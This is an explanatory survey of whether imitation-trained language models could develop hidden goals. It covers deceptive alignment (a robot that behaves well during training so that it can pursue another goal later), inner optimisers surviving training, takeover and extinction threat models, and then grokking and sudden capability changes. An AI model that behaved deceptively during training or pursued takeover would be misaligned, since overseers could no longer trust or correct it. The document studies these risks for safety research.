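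The proof is weak evidence about whether Claude's mathematics has become unlike a person's, because only the longer of two versions seems too long for a person to have written. That version has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone writing 200 lines a day more than 230 years. A version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has only 76,000 lines, or about a year's work at the same rate.

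## Could a highly capable imitator act on aims of its own?

Maia-2, the chess model that computes much of what it needs for a good move and then predicts a blunder, uses its extra skill only for prediction. Some researchers worry that a much more capable imitator could contain an inner optimiser that used the model's skill to pursue a goal nobody gave it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that nobody has yet given a good reason to expect this. But they think a sufficiently capable system trained to plan over the long term could well cause human extinction. Both also worked on the imitator that asks for help and on the silent-teacher experiment.

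Cohen and Hutter argue that a highly advanced imitator probably wouldn't take total control over humanity or let it die out. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, and training pushes a model towards good imitation. Cohen and Hutter infer that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation has to defend every step of the story, and they criticise six such stories.

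They also want regulators to treat imitators more lightly than long-term planners. Few of today's leading models would qualify for lighter treatment, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

### Unwilling or unable?

When Grilo (2024) posted a draft of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett objected that no person has ever been able to take control of humanity. If that is the only reason nobody has done it, we can't infer from history what people would do with the ability. In the notation used earlier, nobody has measured p(a | s) for any situation *s* in which one agent could take over the world.

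Grilo replied that most people have little reason to want so much power. He argued that someone who receives 10 million dollars would rather invest it safely than gamble it for a chance at 10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett agreed that such an imitator would probably avoid very large risks. But he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people wanted 10 trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, if they could get and spend it. He also expects imitators to be safe, but because he doubts that imitation will make them powerful enough to be dangerous. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on that weakness in the long run.

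Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people do want humanity to die out, and that a model could imitate them. A language model learns from a whole population, so it can still predict behavior that very few people would show, and a user could ask for that behavior.

The history therefore gives the argument little support. The argument rests mostly on the claim that very few people would accept human extinction, which is a judgement about motives. Barnett shares that judgement with only moderate confidence. It also applies much better to extinction than to tyranny, since plenty of people have wanted to rule others.

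### Situations nobody has recorded

Even if people would behave decently with enormous power, a model trained to imitate them might not, because its training data contain no examples of anyone in that position. Low log loss on recorded situations doesn't limit how much the model's behavior could differ from people's in unrecorded ones. Readers who accept the last section's claims about predictors could therefore still disagree about whether the model would behave as people would.

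This matters because a Bayesian imitator can't rule out actions a human wouldn't take in new situations, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in earlier work. In the example of the broken traffic signal, the imitator gave pure reward-seeking a probability of about one in a million.

The two papers are compatible, because such behaviour becomes likely only with reinforcement learning. But a probability of one in a million still matters for a popular product. If a billion conversations reached such a situation, the behaviour would occur in about a thousand of them. The one-in-a-million figure comes from an invented example about an idealised predictor, and a real network could make such behaviour far more or less likely. In theory, the imitator that asks for help would avoid the problem by leaving these decisions to a human.

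### Planning without the human limits

People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well will probably learn something like planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that the model is unlikely to learn to plan exactly as people do. A person might look only a certain distance ahead, or stop wanting more of something after getting enough. The model might learn to plan without learning these limits, and it may then have reasons the person never had to gather power.

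Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simplicity would choose it. They answer that the data rule out the optimal version. If the best way to achieve X involves seizing control of the world to make sure of it, then no human has ever acted optimally, and even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from optimal action. A model could fit the data by acting like a person in most situations and optimally in a few special ones, but this is a cumbersome description of the data, so a preference for simplicity is no longer a reason to choose it.

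This is a good reply to the restated argument, but Krueger's original version is harder to dismiss. Suppose people collect firewood until they have ten loads. If every recorded day was too short to collect more than five, then "collect until you have ten" and "collect as much as you can" predict the records equally well. The rule without the limit is simpler, and it applies the same way every day rather than being a patchwork of exceptions. The two rules predict different behavior only on days long enough to collect more than ten loads.

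A few records of longer days would usually show whether there is a limit. Suppose it takes 20 extra bits, or about 14 nats, to describe the limit, and the unlimited version assigns a 1 per cent probability to stopping at ten loads. Each record of someone stopping then counts 4.6 nats against the unlimited version, so four such records are enough to make the limited version the better explanation. Human writing contains a great many examples of people deciding that they have enough money, food or fame, which give a model plenty of evidence about ordinary human limits. Krueger's worry therefore applies mainly to limits that nobody has had the chance to reach, such as restraint in the face of absolute power.

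Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that an imitator's mistakes might be harmless, and that developers could choose kinds of model that are unlikely to learn to plan.

### Does simulating a planner create one?

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do that reasoning. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, this planning ability then identifies controlling people as the best means to its ends and starts controlling them.

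They object that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions cause. Suppose an imitator is predicting an engineer who wants to manufacture computers and can type emails and use a bank account. The routine works out which keys the engineer would press. That doesn't manufacture any computers, because nobody has sent the emails or spent the money. For the routine to act on the world by itself, its list of actions would have to consist of writing values into the memory of the machine it runs on. An engineer doesn't have those options, so an imitator that ran the routine with them wouldn't predict the engineer any better.

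Cohen and Hutter add that human planning is a bit lazy and usually good enough, while the argument depends on a planner that would use every available resource. Predicting people requires only human-like planning.

A developer can easily connect the model's text to real actions, however. If a program sends whatever emails the model writes, it carries out the plan of the engineer the model is imitating. This could be harmful if the model is imitating a fraudster, but the behaviour would serve the imitated person's goal rather than an aim of the model's own.

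A more worrying consequence of Yudkowsky's premise is that later training could redirect the routine, even if it never takes over by itself. Jiao and colleagues redirected an existing ability when they retrained Maia-2's last layer. A planner that a model learned for predicting engineers might be just as easy to attach to a new goal, and reinforcement learning on a language model starts with the abilities the model learned through imitation.

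### Imitating for an ulterior reason

The best-known argument that an inner optimiser could hide comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the hypothetical behaviour deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training is supposed to make the robot go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips. After each of the first two, the training program changes the robot's goal to A if the robot went to B. After the second trip, the goal stays fixed.

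If the robot goes straight to B, it gets there once before training changes its goal. If it goes to A twice first, it then reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would therefore behave perfectly during training.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this:

1. The inner optimiser has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. It has some model of the fact that training selects for certain behaviour, and of what that behaviour is.
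3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

If its goal concerned only the current trip, the robot would have no reason to protect its future self and would go to B at once. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage goals that extend beyond one episode. They think this is most likely when a task requires such goals, for instance because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones.

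Pure next-token prediction isn't a task of that kind. The training text is already written, so the model's predictions can't change the next word it receives or the next document. A goal that extends across documents can't lower the log loss. A language model can meet the other two conditions more easily, because its training text includes many descriptions of how developers train language models and when they release them.

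#### Does the model know it can affect anything?

Cohen and Hutter point out that the corner example involves a reinforcement learner, and object to drawing conclusions about one algorithm from the behaviour of another. They also give two reasons why the argument fails for imitators.

A part of the network that helps predict human actions needs a lot of information about the outside world, but it does not need to believe that its own choices affect that world. All the effects that matter for prediction take place inside the computation, which ends when the model outputs its probabilities. To plan for after training, this part would also have to assume that it is a program running on a machine on Earth, because it could not simply observe this.

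This reply is probably weaker for current language models than for an imitator that learns only from people. Pretraining data include text that earlier models wrote, and must also include many reports of its effects. The idea that a language model's output affects the world would help somewhat in predicting such text, but a model would still need to apply that idea to itself.

#### Would training wear the hidden part away?

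Cohen and Hutter's other reason is that training would degrade a hidden optimiser whatever the optimiser did. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the hidden optimiser's only useful job is to pass on that part's answer unchanged, which doesn't require an optimiser. Training should therefore replace the optimiser with something that always passes the answer on, or reuse its weights to improve the predictions.

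A simplified network shows how far the argument goes. Suppose the output is a mixture of the human imitation, with share *g*, and the hidden optimiser's own plan, with share 1 − *g*. A single internal score *z* sets the share:

*g* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the optimiser's plan gives zero probability to what the person did, the log loss pushes *z* upwards with a strength of 1 − *g*. This push is 0.5 when the network imitates half the time and 0.001 when it imitates 99.9 per cent of the time. Training therefore stops the optimiser from interfering on the training examples. But as interference there becomes rarer, the log loss has less effect on the part that controls whether the optimiser interferes, and it has no effect on weights that matter only after training.

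Cohen and Hutter say that the change to the optimiser's weights is very unlikely to be exactly zero. That may be right in a large network where everything is connected, but a small change towards *more* imitation on familiar inputs need not remove a plan for unfamiliar ones. Hubinger and colleagues expected something like this, suggesting that once an inner optimiser acts only to pass training, its goal could "crystallise" because the goal no longer affects its output. Only random drift and any preference for simpler networks would then change the goal.

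That preference could still be enough. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight decays toward zero unless the loss gradient keeps restoring it. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an unused weight falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps and to less than 1 per cent after 500,000. The hidden part might avoid this if its weights also helped reduce the loss, for example because the model used the same planner to predict people who plan. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, then receives only pictures. Its ability to name artists would fade as the shared weights adapted to pictures.

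There is some evidence that bad behaviour can survive in this way. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues mentioned earlier, later harmless training hid bad behaviour without removing it. However, the researchers had deliberately introduced that behaviour, and fine-tuning is very short compared with pretraining. Their result makes it less likely that training reliably removes a hidden tendency, but it is not evidence that imitation would create one.

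Cohen and Hutter don't regard their argument as conclusive, since it depends on the design of the network. Its most convincing part is that a hidden optimiser has to develop gradually, and training for prediction doesn't favour it until it controls something useful. Hubinger seems to agree that prediction is a relatively favourable case. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he and his colleagues expect that ensuring a model is only a predictor could be quite difficult, but they call this the easiest such problem they know of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive.

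### Three less direct routes

The other three arguments that Cohen and Hutter criticise rely on assumptions that are more unusual. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a good predictor must choose what to think about, that this requires a goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity's resources. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might seriously consider that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert well-timed mistakes to gain influence over our world. Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a model could mistake its own recent text for the origin story of a superintelligence and continue the story to its end.

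### Imitating an optimiser or optimising to imitate

Yudkowsky wrote that training a powerful system on human thoughts would, in the limit, produce an inner optimiser that figures out how to imitate them. In a 2022 online exchange with him, Christiano accepted that this could happen, but asked whether a dangerous optimiser would appear before or after superhuman behaviour.

A model that writes an excellent design for a bridge may be imitating an engineer, including the engineer's search for a good design. Its optimisation then serves the engineer's purposes. Alternatively, the model may contain an optimiser that searches for whatever calculation best predicts the engineer's next word, and uses the engineer's purposes only as information for making that prediction. Real models would probably be a mixture of the two, but only an optimiser that imitates as a means to something else could have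 a reason to stop imitating.

Christiano thought that the language models of the time were clearly closer to the imitated engineer. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate human problem-solving than by giving them a text where they had to solve the problem to predict what someone would write next. He counted each stronger model with this property as weak evidence that any transition would come later. He thought human history was also weak evidence for this, because the gap between people and chimpanzees is so closely tied to language. He added that a system can be superhuman without a dangerous inner optimiser, for example by imitating people very fast.

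Today's reasoning models also do better when they write out their steps, but they are weaker evidence on this question because both imitation and reinforcement learning have shaped those steps.

#### Kosoy's argument from sophistication

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI, replied with a reason to expect a transition. She treats the imitator as a Bayesian predictor that gives more weight to simple hypotheses it has enough computing power to evaluate.

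Once networks are large enough, their possible hypotheses will include an accurate description of a human brain. But a brain takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so a preference for simplicity gives that hypothesis very little weight. A cleverer reasoner who understood the wider world could shorten the description by inferring many of the brain's features from their causes, such as evolutionary history, instead of listing them. The imitator can't do this just by modelling the whole world with brains in it, because such a model would take too much computation and would also need complicated rules to connect the simulated world to the words in the training data.

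Kosoy concludes that hypotheses that reason better than the learning process containing them will replace plain imitation. She thinks reasoning this good can't be entirely separated from pursuing goals, so those hypotheses would be agents. She expects this change to happen before an AI succeeds at any task that requires equally sophisticated reasoning. She couldn't identify a concrete milestone for it, and found it plausible that the language models of 2022 hadn't reached that point.

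Another participant objected that simplicity may be the wrong measure. Simple learning procedures such as gradient descent, the method used to adjust a network's weights, take a great deal of computation. A very simple but slow inner reasoner might therefore need more computation than a network has for each word. Kosoy was not reassured, because imitating a brain already takes considerable computation and an inner optimiser would add little to it.

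The most doubtful step is from good reasoning to having goals. Kosoy derives it from her own theories of rational agents, and nobody has shown that it holds for neural networks. Without it, we can predict only that advanced imitators will understand people by understanding the world, which they could do without having aims. Cohen and Hutter make a similar objection to Christiano's intelligent broadcasters, arguing that if agents can explain the data by using a simple rule, the rule without the agents is simpler still. Kosoy would answer that at this level of sophistication, using the rule requires an agent.

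### The actress and the drunks

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a model trained to imitate people to an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar, each as an individual. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't become drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would work against real drunkenness, because being drunk would make her thinking sloppy and she might confuse one drunk with another.

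They acknowledge that people often predict each other's anger by feeling a little of it, which works because people have similar brains. A language model starts with nothing like a human mind, so they expect it to find other ways to predict people. They conclude that a model trained only on kind and noble words would give a moving performance without any kindness behind it.

The actress analogy makes a good case that a model can predict a state without being in it. The case is weaker for aims, partly because drunkenness is an unusually favourable example. Training would remove drunkenness because it makes prediction worse. That reason doesn't obviously apply to kindness, though training might not produce kindness either. A real actress also has a life and plans outside the theatre. The analogy assumes that the model has an equivalent, but a pure predictor may have no purposes apart from its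 performance.

To keep users safe, it may be enough that a model always does what a decent person would do, whether or not anything inside it resembles decency. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on this, since they claim only that training aims at behaviour indistinguishable from a human's.

The difficulty with the reply is now the word "always". An actress with private plans might drop the role when it no longer served them, which is deceptive alignment again. Even without such plans, she could fail if the scene went beyond anything she had seen the character do and she had to guess. Yudkowsky doubted in 2018 that an AI could imitate a person closely enough to remain good under strange conditions, such as being one of a vast number of copies organised into a bureaucracy. Language models have since become useful imitators that broadly share people's common sense about right and wrong, which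 makes his doubt look less reasonable for ordinary conditions. But their character is easy to disturb. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code began to praise dictators, and this can be explained without assuming that the models had private plans.

### What experiments on pure predictors can decide

Models trained only by prediction are the most informative here, because reinforcement learning can't explain what they do. In their silent-teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues started with one such model, the base version of Mixtral. It gave enough probability to strange, repetitive silence for reinforcement learning to exploit. But the researchers' reward supplied the goal of scoring well on the sentiment classifier, so the experiment shows how an imitator can fail to restrain someone else's goal, but not whether imitation creates a goal.

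The 2026 experiment on Maia-2 found that the model had skill it did not use. An inner optimiser would need such skill, but a plain predictor would have it too. When Centaur played alone and departed from human behaviour, it either stuck with a poor slot machine or chose almost at random, and neither failure looks like the pursuit of a goal.

Researchers could test some of the disputed steps directly. They could check whether training gradually removes a hidden optimiser by building one into a small model, continuing to train the model only on human text, and measuring how long the optimiser lasts. They could also easily repeat Christiano's observation with successive base models. If larger models became better at solving a problem in order to predict a text than at solving it by writing out human-style reasoning, that would support Yudkowsky and Kosoy.

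A negative result would be harder to interpret. Good behaviour alone can't rule out an optimiser that imitates people for an ulterior reason, because such an optimiser would also behave well in any test it detected. No laboratory can safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the world, which is the situation where Cohen and Hutter's prediction matters most.

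## Can longer training on the same data produce new behaviour?

Vanessa Kosoy expects imitators to turn into something else as networks become large enough to contain better reasoners. But a single network's behaviour could also change just because its developer trains it for longer. If the data determine what a model does, further training on the same data should only refine existing behaviour. McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT runs are evidence against a strict version of the claim that data determine behaviour, because networks trained on identical examples treated unfamiliar sentences differently. The runs don't show whether one network's behaviour stops changing once it has fitted its examples.

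A team at OpenAI discovered by accident that longer training on the same data may produce new behaviour, after they left a small network training long past the point where engineers usually stop (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

### Learning the rule long after the examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on clock arithmetic. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which is one hour past a full turn. The researchers used half of the 9,312 possible divisions for training and kept the other half for testing. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 49 comes after 48.

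The network got almost all its training examples right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. On the other half of the examples, which were left out of training, it did little better than chance, about 1 in 97, until roughly step 100,000. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly perfect near step 1,000,000. At the team's usual 512 examples per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the same 4,656 divisions. Power and colleagues call this delayed success grokking.

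The delay was longer when the network had less data. In a related task, when the training set contained about 25 to 30 per cent of all cases, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen cases tended to rise together. Longer training didn't always help. For one complicated formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network only memorised the cases it was trained on, even when they made up 95 per cent of the total.

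### Adding by turning around a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after the change. Theirs had one layer and learned addition on a 113-hour clock from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The method is easier to follow on a clock with five hours, where 3 + 4 = 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
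2. Combine the angles, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for the sine. The total is 504 degrees, which points in the same direction as 144.
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the total minus 72*c* degrees. The right answer cancels the total exactly and scores 1, the highest possible cosine.
4. Do the same with a different number of degrees per hour, and add the scores.

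| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 72° per hour | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at 144° per hour | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The extra speeds matter more on a bigger clock. At the slowest speed on a 113-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one hour scores 0.998. The network used five speeds. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and answers that are off by one hour score about −2.

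Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five speeds made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Training on these sums doesn't always produce this method, however. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task.

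### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for traces of it earlier in training, using two measures of loss. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five speeds. For the excluded loss, they deleted those parts and tested the network on its training examples. A network that had only memorised those examples should still get them right.

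For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. From then until pass 9,400, the circular method gradually took over sums the network had already memorised, as shown by a rise in the excluded loss and the start of a fall in the restricted loss. The ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and unseen sums, so a developer watching only those curves would have missed the change. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the loss on unseen sums suddenly dropped.

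Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading of the memorised answers to weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights. Cohen and Hutter expect something similar to happen to a hidden optimiser that training doesn't need. The memorised answers were easy to remove, though, because the circular method did the same job with smaller weights.

Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). But Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a delay without it in a simplified model. Weight decay therefore can't be the only cause.

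The two special losses are hard to use as advance warning of the jump, because calculating them requires knowing which speeds the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

### A sudden change in language models

Language models also change abruptly, though the clearest case comes early in training. Transformers contain attention heads, units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, these induction heads make B more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. One records, at each token, which token came before it. The other finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and makes that earlier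 token more likely to come next. The rule works even on random tokens, so it applies to text unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. The advantage at the 500th token was below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't link two heads in this way, showed none of these changes.

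After the change in behaviour, a model tested on the opening of the first Harry Potter book was much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. But it was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". A change that lowers the average loss can therefore make a model worse at predicting the writer in particular places.

In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced how much earlier text helped the model predict what came next. For large models, the evidence that these heads are responsible is mainly correlational. The models were also trained on new text throughout, so the experiment shows sudden change during training on one kind of data, not during repeated training on the same examples.

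### Looking for late changes in language models

During pretraining, developers usually train a large language model on each text about once, not 110,000 times, so researchers have looked for looser versions of grokking.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found groups of training texts on which the loss had become low and stable, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on those questions rose only after the loss on the matching texts had flattened, and the delay was longer for harder material.

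Three things weaken this evidence. The model kept reading new text during the delay, which could have taught it the answers. Li and colleagues also focused on questions that the model ended up answering correctly, so its accuracy on them was bound to rise at some point. Finally, they fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. As Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, this makes it hard to know how much pretraining alone contributed.

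Muckatira and colleagues avoided the last problem by testing grammar directly. They gave small models pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. They separated pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose key phrase did not. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps before they reached it on the others. Dividing the pairs at random didn't reproduce the delay.

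A delay of a few hundred steps is far shorter than the one Power and colleagues found. The researchers also chose the five patterns from a collection of 67, excluding, among others, 19 that the models learned almost immediately and 27 that they never learned reliably. Once the models had learned a pattern, further training changed their predictions of the relevant phrases very little.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that language models repeatedly jump between matching surface patterns and applying more general rules throughout pretraining, even while the loss and standard benchmark scores appear stable. Some intermediate checkpoints generalised better on reasoning and alignment than the final model did. If this holds widely, a developer who compares two checkpoints by their benchmark scores could choose the one that behaves worse on unfamiliar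 inputs. But Wen and colleagues suspect that the jumps depend on which text the model has read most recently. If so, changes in the data cause the jumps, and they are not evidence that longer training on the same data can produce new behaviour.

### Do abilities appear suddenly, or only scores?

A separate dispute concerns larger models rather than longer training. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear suddenly above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how the abilities are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point that accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

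Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If the digits are independent, steady improvement on each one looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Log loss per digit | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Someone who tests only the first and last of these models sees an ability appear suddenly. Measuring log loss would have shown the progress in between, which helps with forecasting. The change in behaviour is still real, because a person who needs the whole number to be correct gets almost nothing useful from the first model and a usable answer from the last.

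*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some reported jumps but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous measures. Researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and in internal activity during single training runs. They don't yet know which jumps in behaviour correspond to a real change of mechanism.

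Averaging can also make sudden changes look smooth. If a model acquires many small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its average loss falls smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes by grouping examples whose losses fell at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the digits by position. When they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, they could identify when the model learned to carry.

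Grokking doesn't fit either side's account neatly. The loss on unseen sums dropped suddenly, even though loss is a continuous measure. Another measure changed more gradually, but the researchers could construct it only after they understood the finished network.

### What "no capability growth" can mean

Whether a model must become more capable to do anything new, as people sometimes argue, depends on which measure of capability they expect to stay flat.

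A flat training loss is poor evidence that a model's behaviour on new inputs has stopped changing. Power and colleagues' network changed how it handled new inputs after its training loss had flattened. In pretraining, the loss is an average that hides most changes in behaviour, and Olsson and colleagues remark that the effect of learning arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

The exception is when the loss on fresh data has reached its lowest possible value, because the model's probabilities then can't change within the training distribution. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, came close to this situation by using artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. They continued training after the loss had converged and used each checkpoint as the starting point for a new task, and accuracy on the new tasks kept rising.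 The model's internal representations were still changing even though its predictions had nearly stopped, and further training could turn those internal changes into different behaviour.

A model's behaviour in new situations can also change while its scores on familiar tests stay flat. The clearest measurements of this come from models trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can succeed by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, as English speakers do. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A model that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", which no fluent speaker would say.

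Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained models on examples where both rules give the same answer. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence soon levelled off. At that point, when earlier researchers had stopped training, the models got fewer than half of the new kind right on average. With much longer training, the average rose to around 80 per cent, so longer training made these models more like people. Very shallow and very deep networks mostly failed to make this change, even with the same data and just as much training.

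Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the change can also go back and forth. They trained models from 50 random starting points on several versions of the data, and every model got all the familiar sentences right. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were stable, but in some runs accuracy on the new kind of sentence swung widely from one checkpoint to another. Every run that settled followed one rule consistently, so it scored either 0 or 100 per cent on the new sentences. A developer with an unstable run could therefore train for a few thousand more steps, see no difference on any familiar test, and have a model that forms questions differently. These were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models.

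If scores on *new* tests are also flat, that is better evidence, but only about the inputs tested. A model can keep a score of 50 per cent while getting a different half of the questions right. Similarly, in Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens stayed at 0.4 nats while predictions of the 50th token kept improving. A flat score also can't rule out a later jump. Nanda and colleagues' network made no progress on unseen sums for thousands of passes through the data, while training built the method that eventually solved them.

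In practice, scores are rarely flat. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that benchmark results fluctuate between checkpoints, and that combining several checkpoints reduces the fluctuation. Without this kind of averaging, a tester could easily mistake noise for a new behaviour or dismiss a new behaviour as noise.

### How often longer training changes little

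Dramatic grokking seems unusual outside artificial tasks. The delay disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly non-standard set-up, and the effect was fairly weak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that in large-scale training, results on test data typically follow results on training data closely.

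Language models also develop in a fairly regular way. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Models with different designs and training data went through the same phases. This is good evidence about ordinary English text, but weaker evidence about rare situations, because they contribute almost nothing to that variation.

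Repeating the data usually brings diminishing returns. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a rule from earlier research in which each further pass is worth a fraction δ of the one before. Reading *n* tokens over and over then has the same effect as reading

*n* + *n*δ + *n*δ² + … = *n* / (1 − δ)

fresh tokens once. If each pass is worth half the previous one, endless repetition is equivalent to only twice as much text. In the paper's own experiments, however, the loss eventually went *up* after too many repetitions, so very long training did change the models, but for the worse.

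The data don't completely determine even a model's average performance, because the way a developer repeats them matters too. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on the same text until they had almost stopped improving, and found that the number of examples per step materially affected their final performance. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning, several passes over a small collection can work better than a single pass over a larger one.

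The content of the training data may matter more than the length of training. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different sentence structures among the training statements that the model only had to copy. With fewer than five structures, the models were stable because they memorised them. With between 5 and 20, many runs swung back and forth. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the rule that English speakers use, provided the copied statements included clauses in the middle of a sentence, like "who doesn't sing". Large models are trained on text with far more varied everyday grammar, which is a reason to expect stable behaviour there. On rare subjects, that text may include only a handful of similar examples, and the models' behaviour could be as unstable as in Qin and colleagues' runs with 5 to 20 structures.

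## Can a model with frozen weights behave in new ways?

All the changes in the last section happened while training was adjusting the weights. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so one might expect a model that passed its tests to keep behaving as it did in them.

### A fitted curve doesn't change its mind

A statistician can fit a straight line to some points by choosing the slope and intercept that make the squared errors as small as possible. The line itself isn't trying to reduce errors, and it doesn't change after it is fitted. Training a neural network sets billions of numbers instead of two, but in a broadly similar way. Some programmers therefore think the word "training" is misleading, because it suggests an animal that might turn on its owner.

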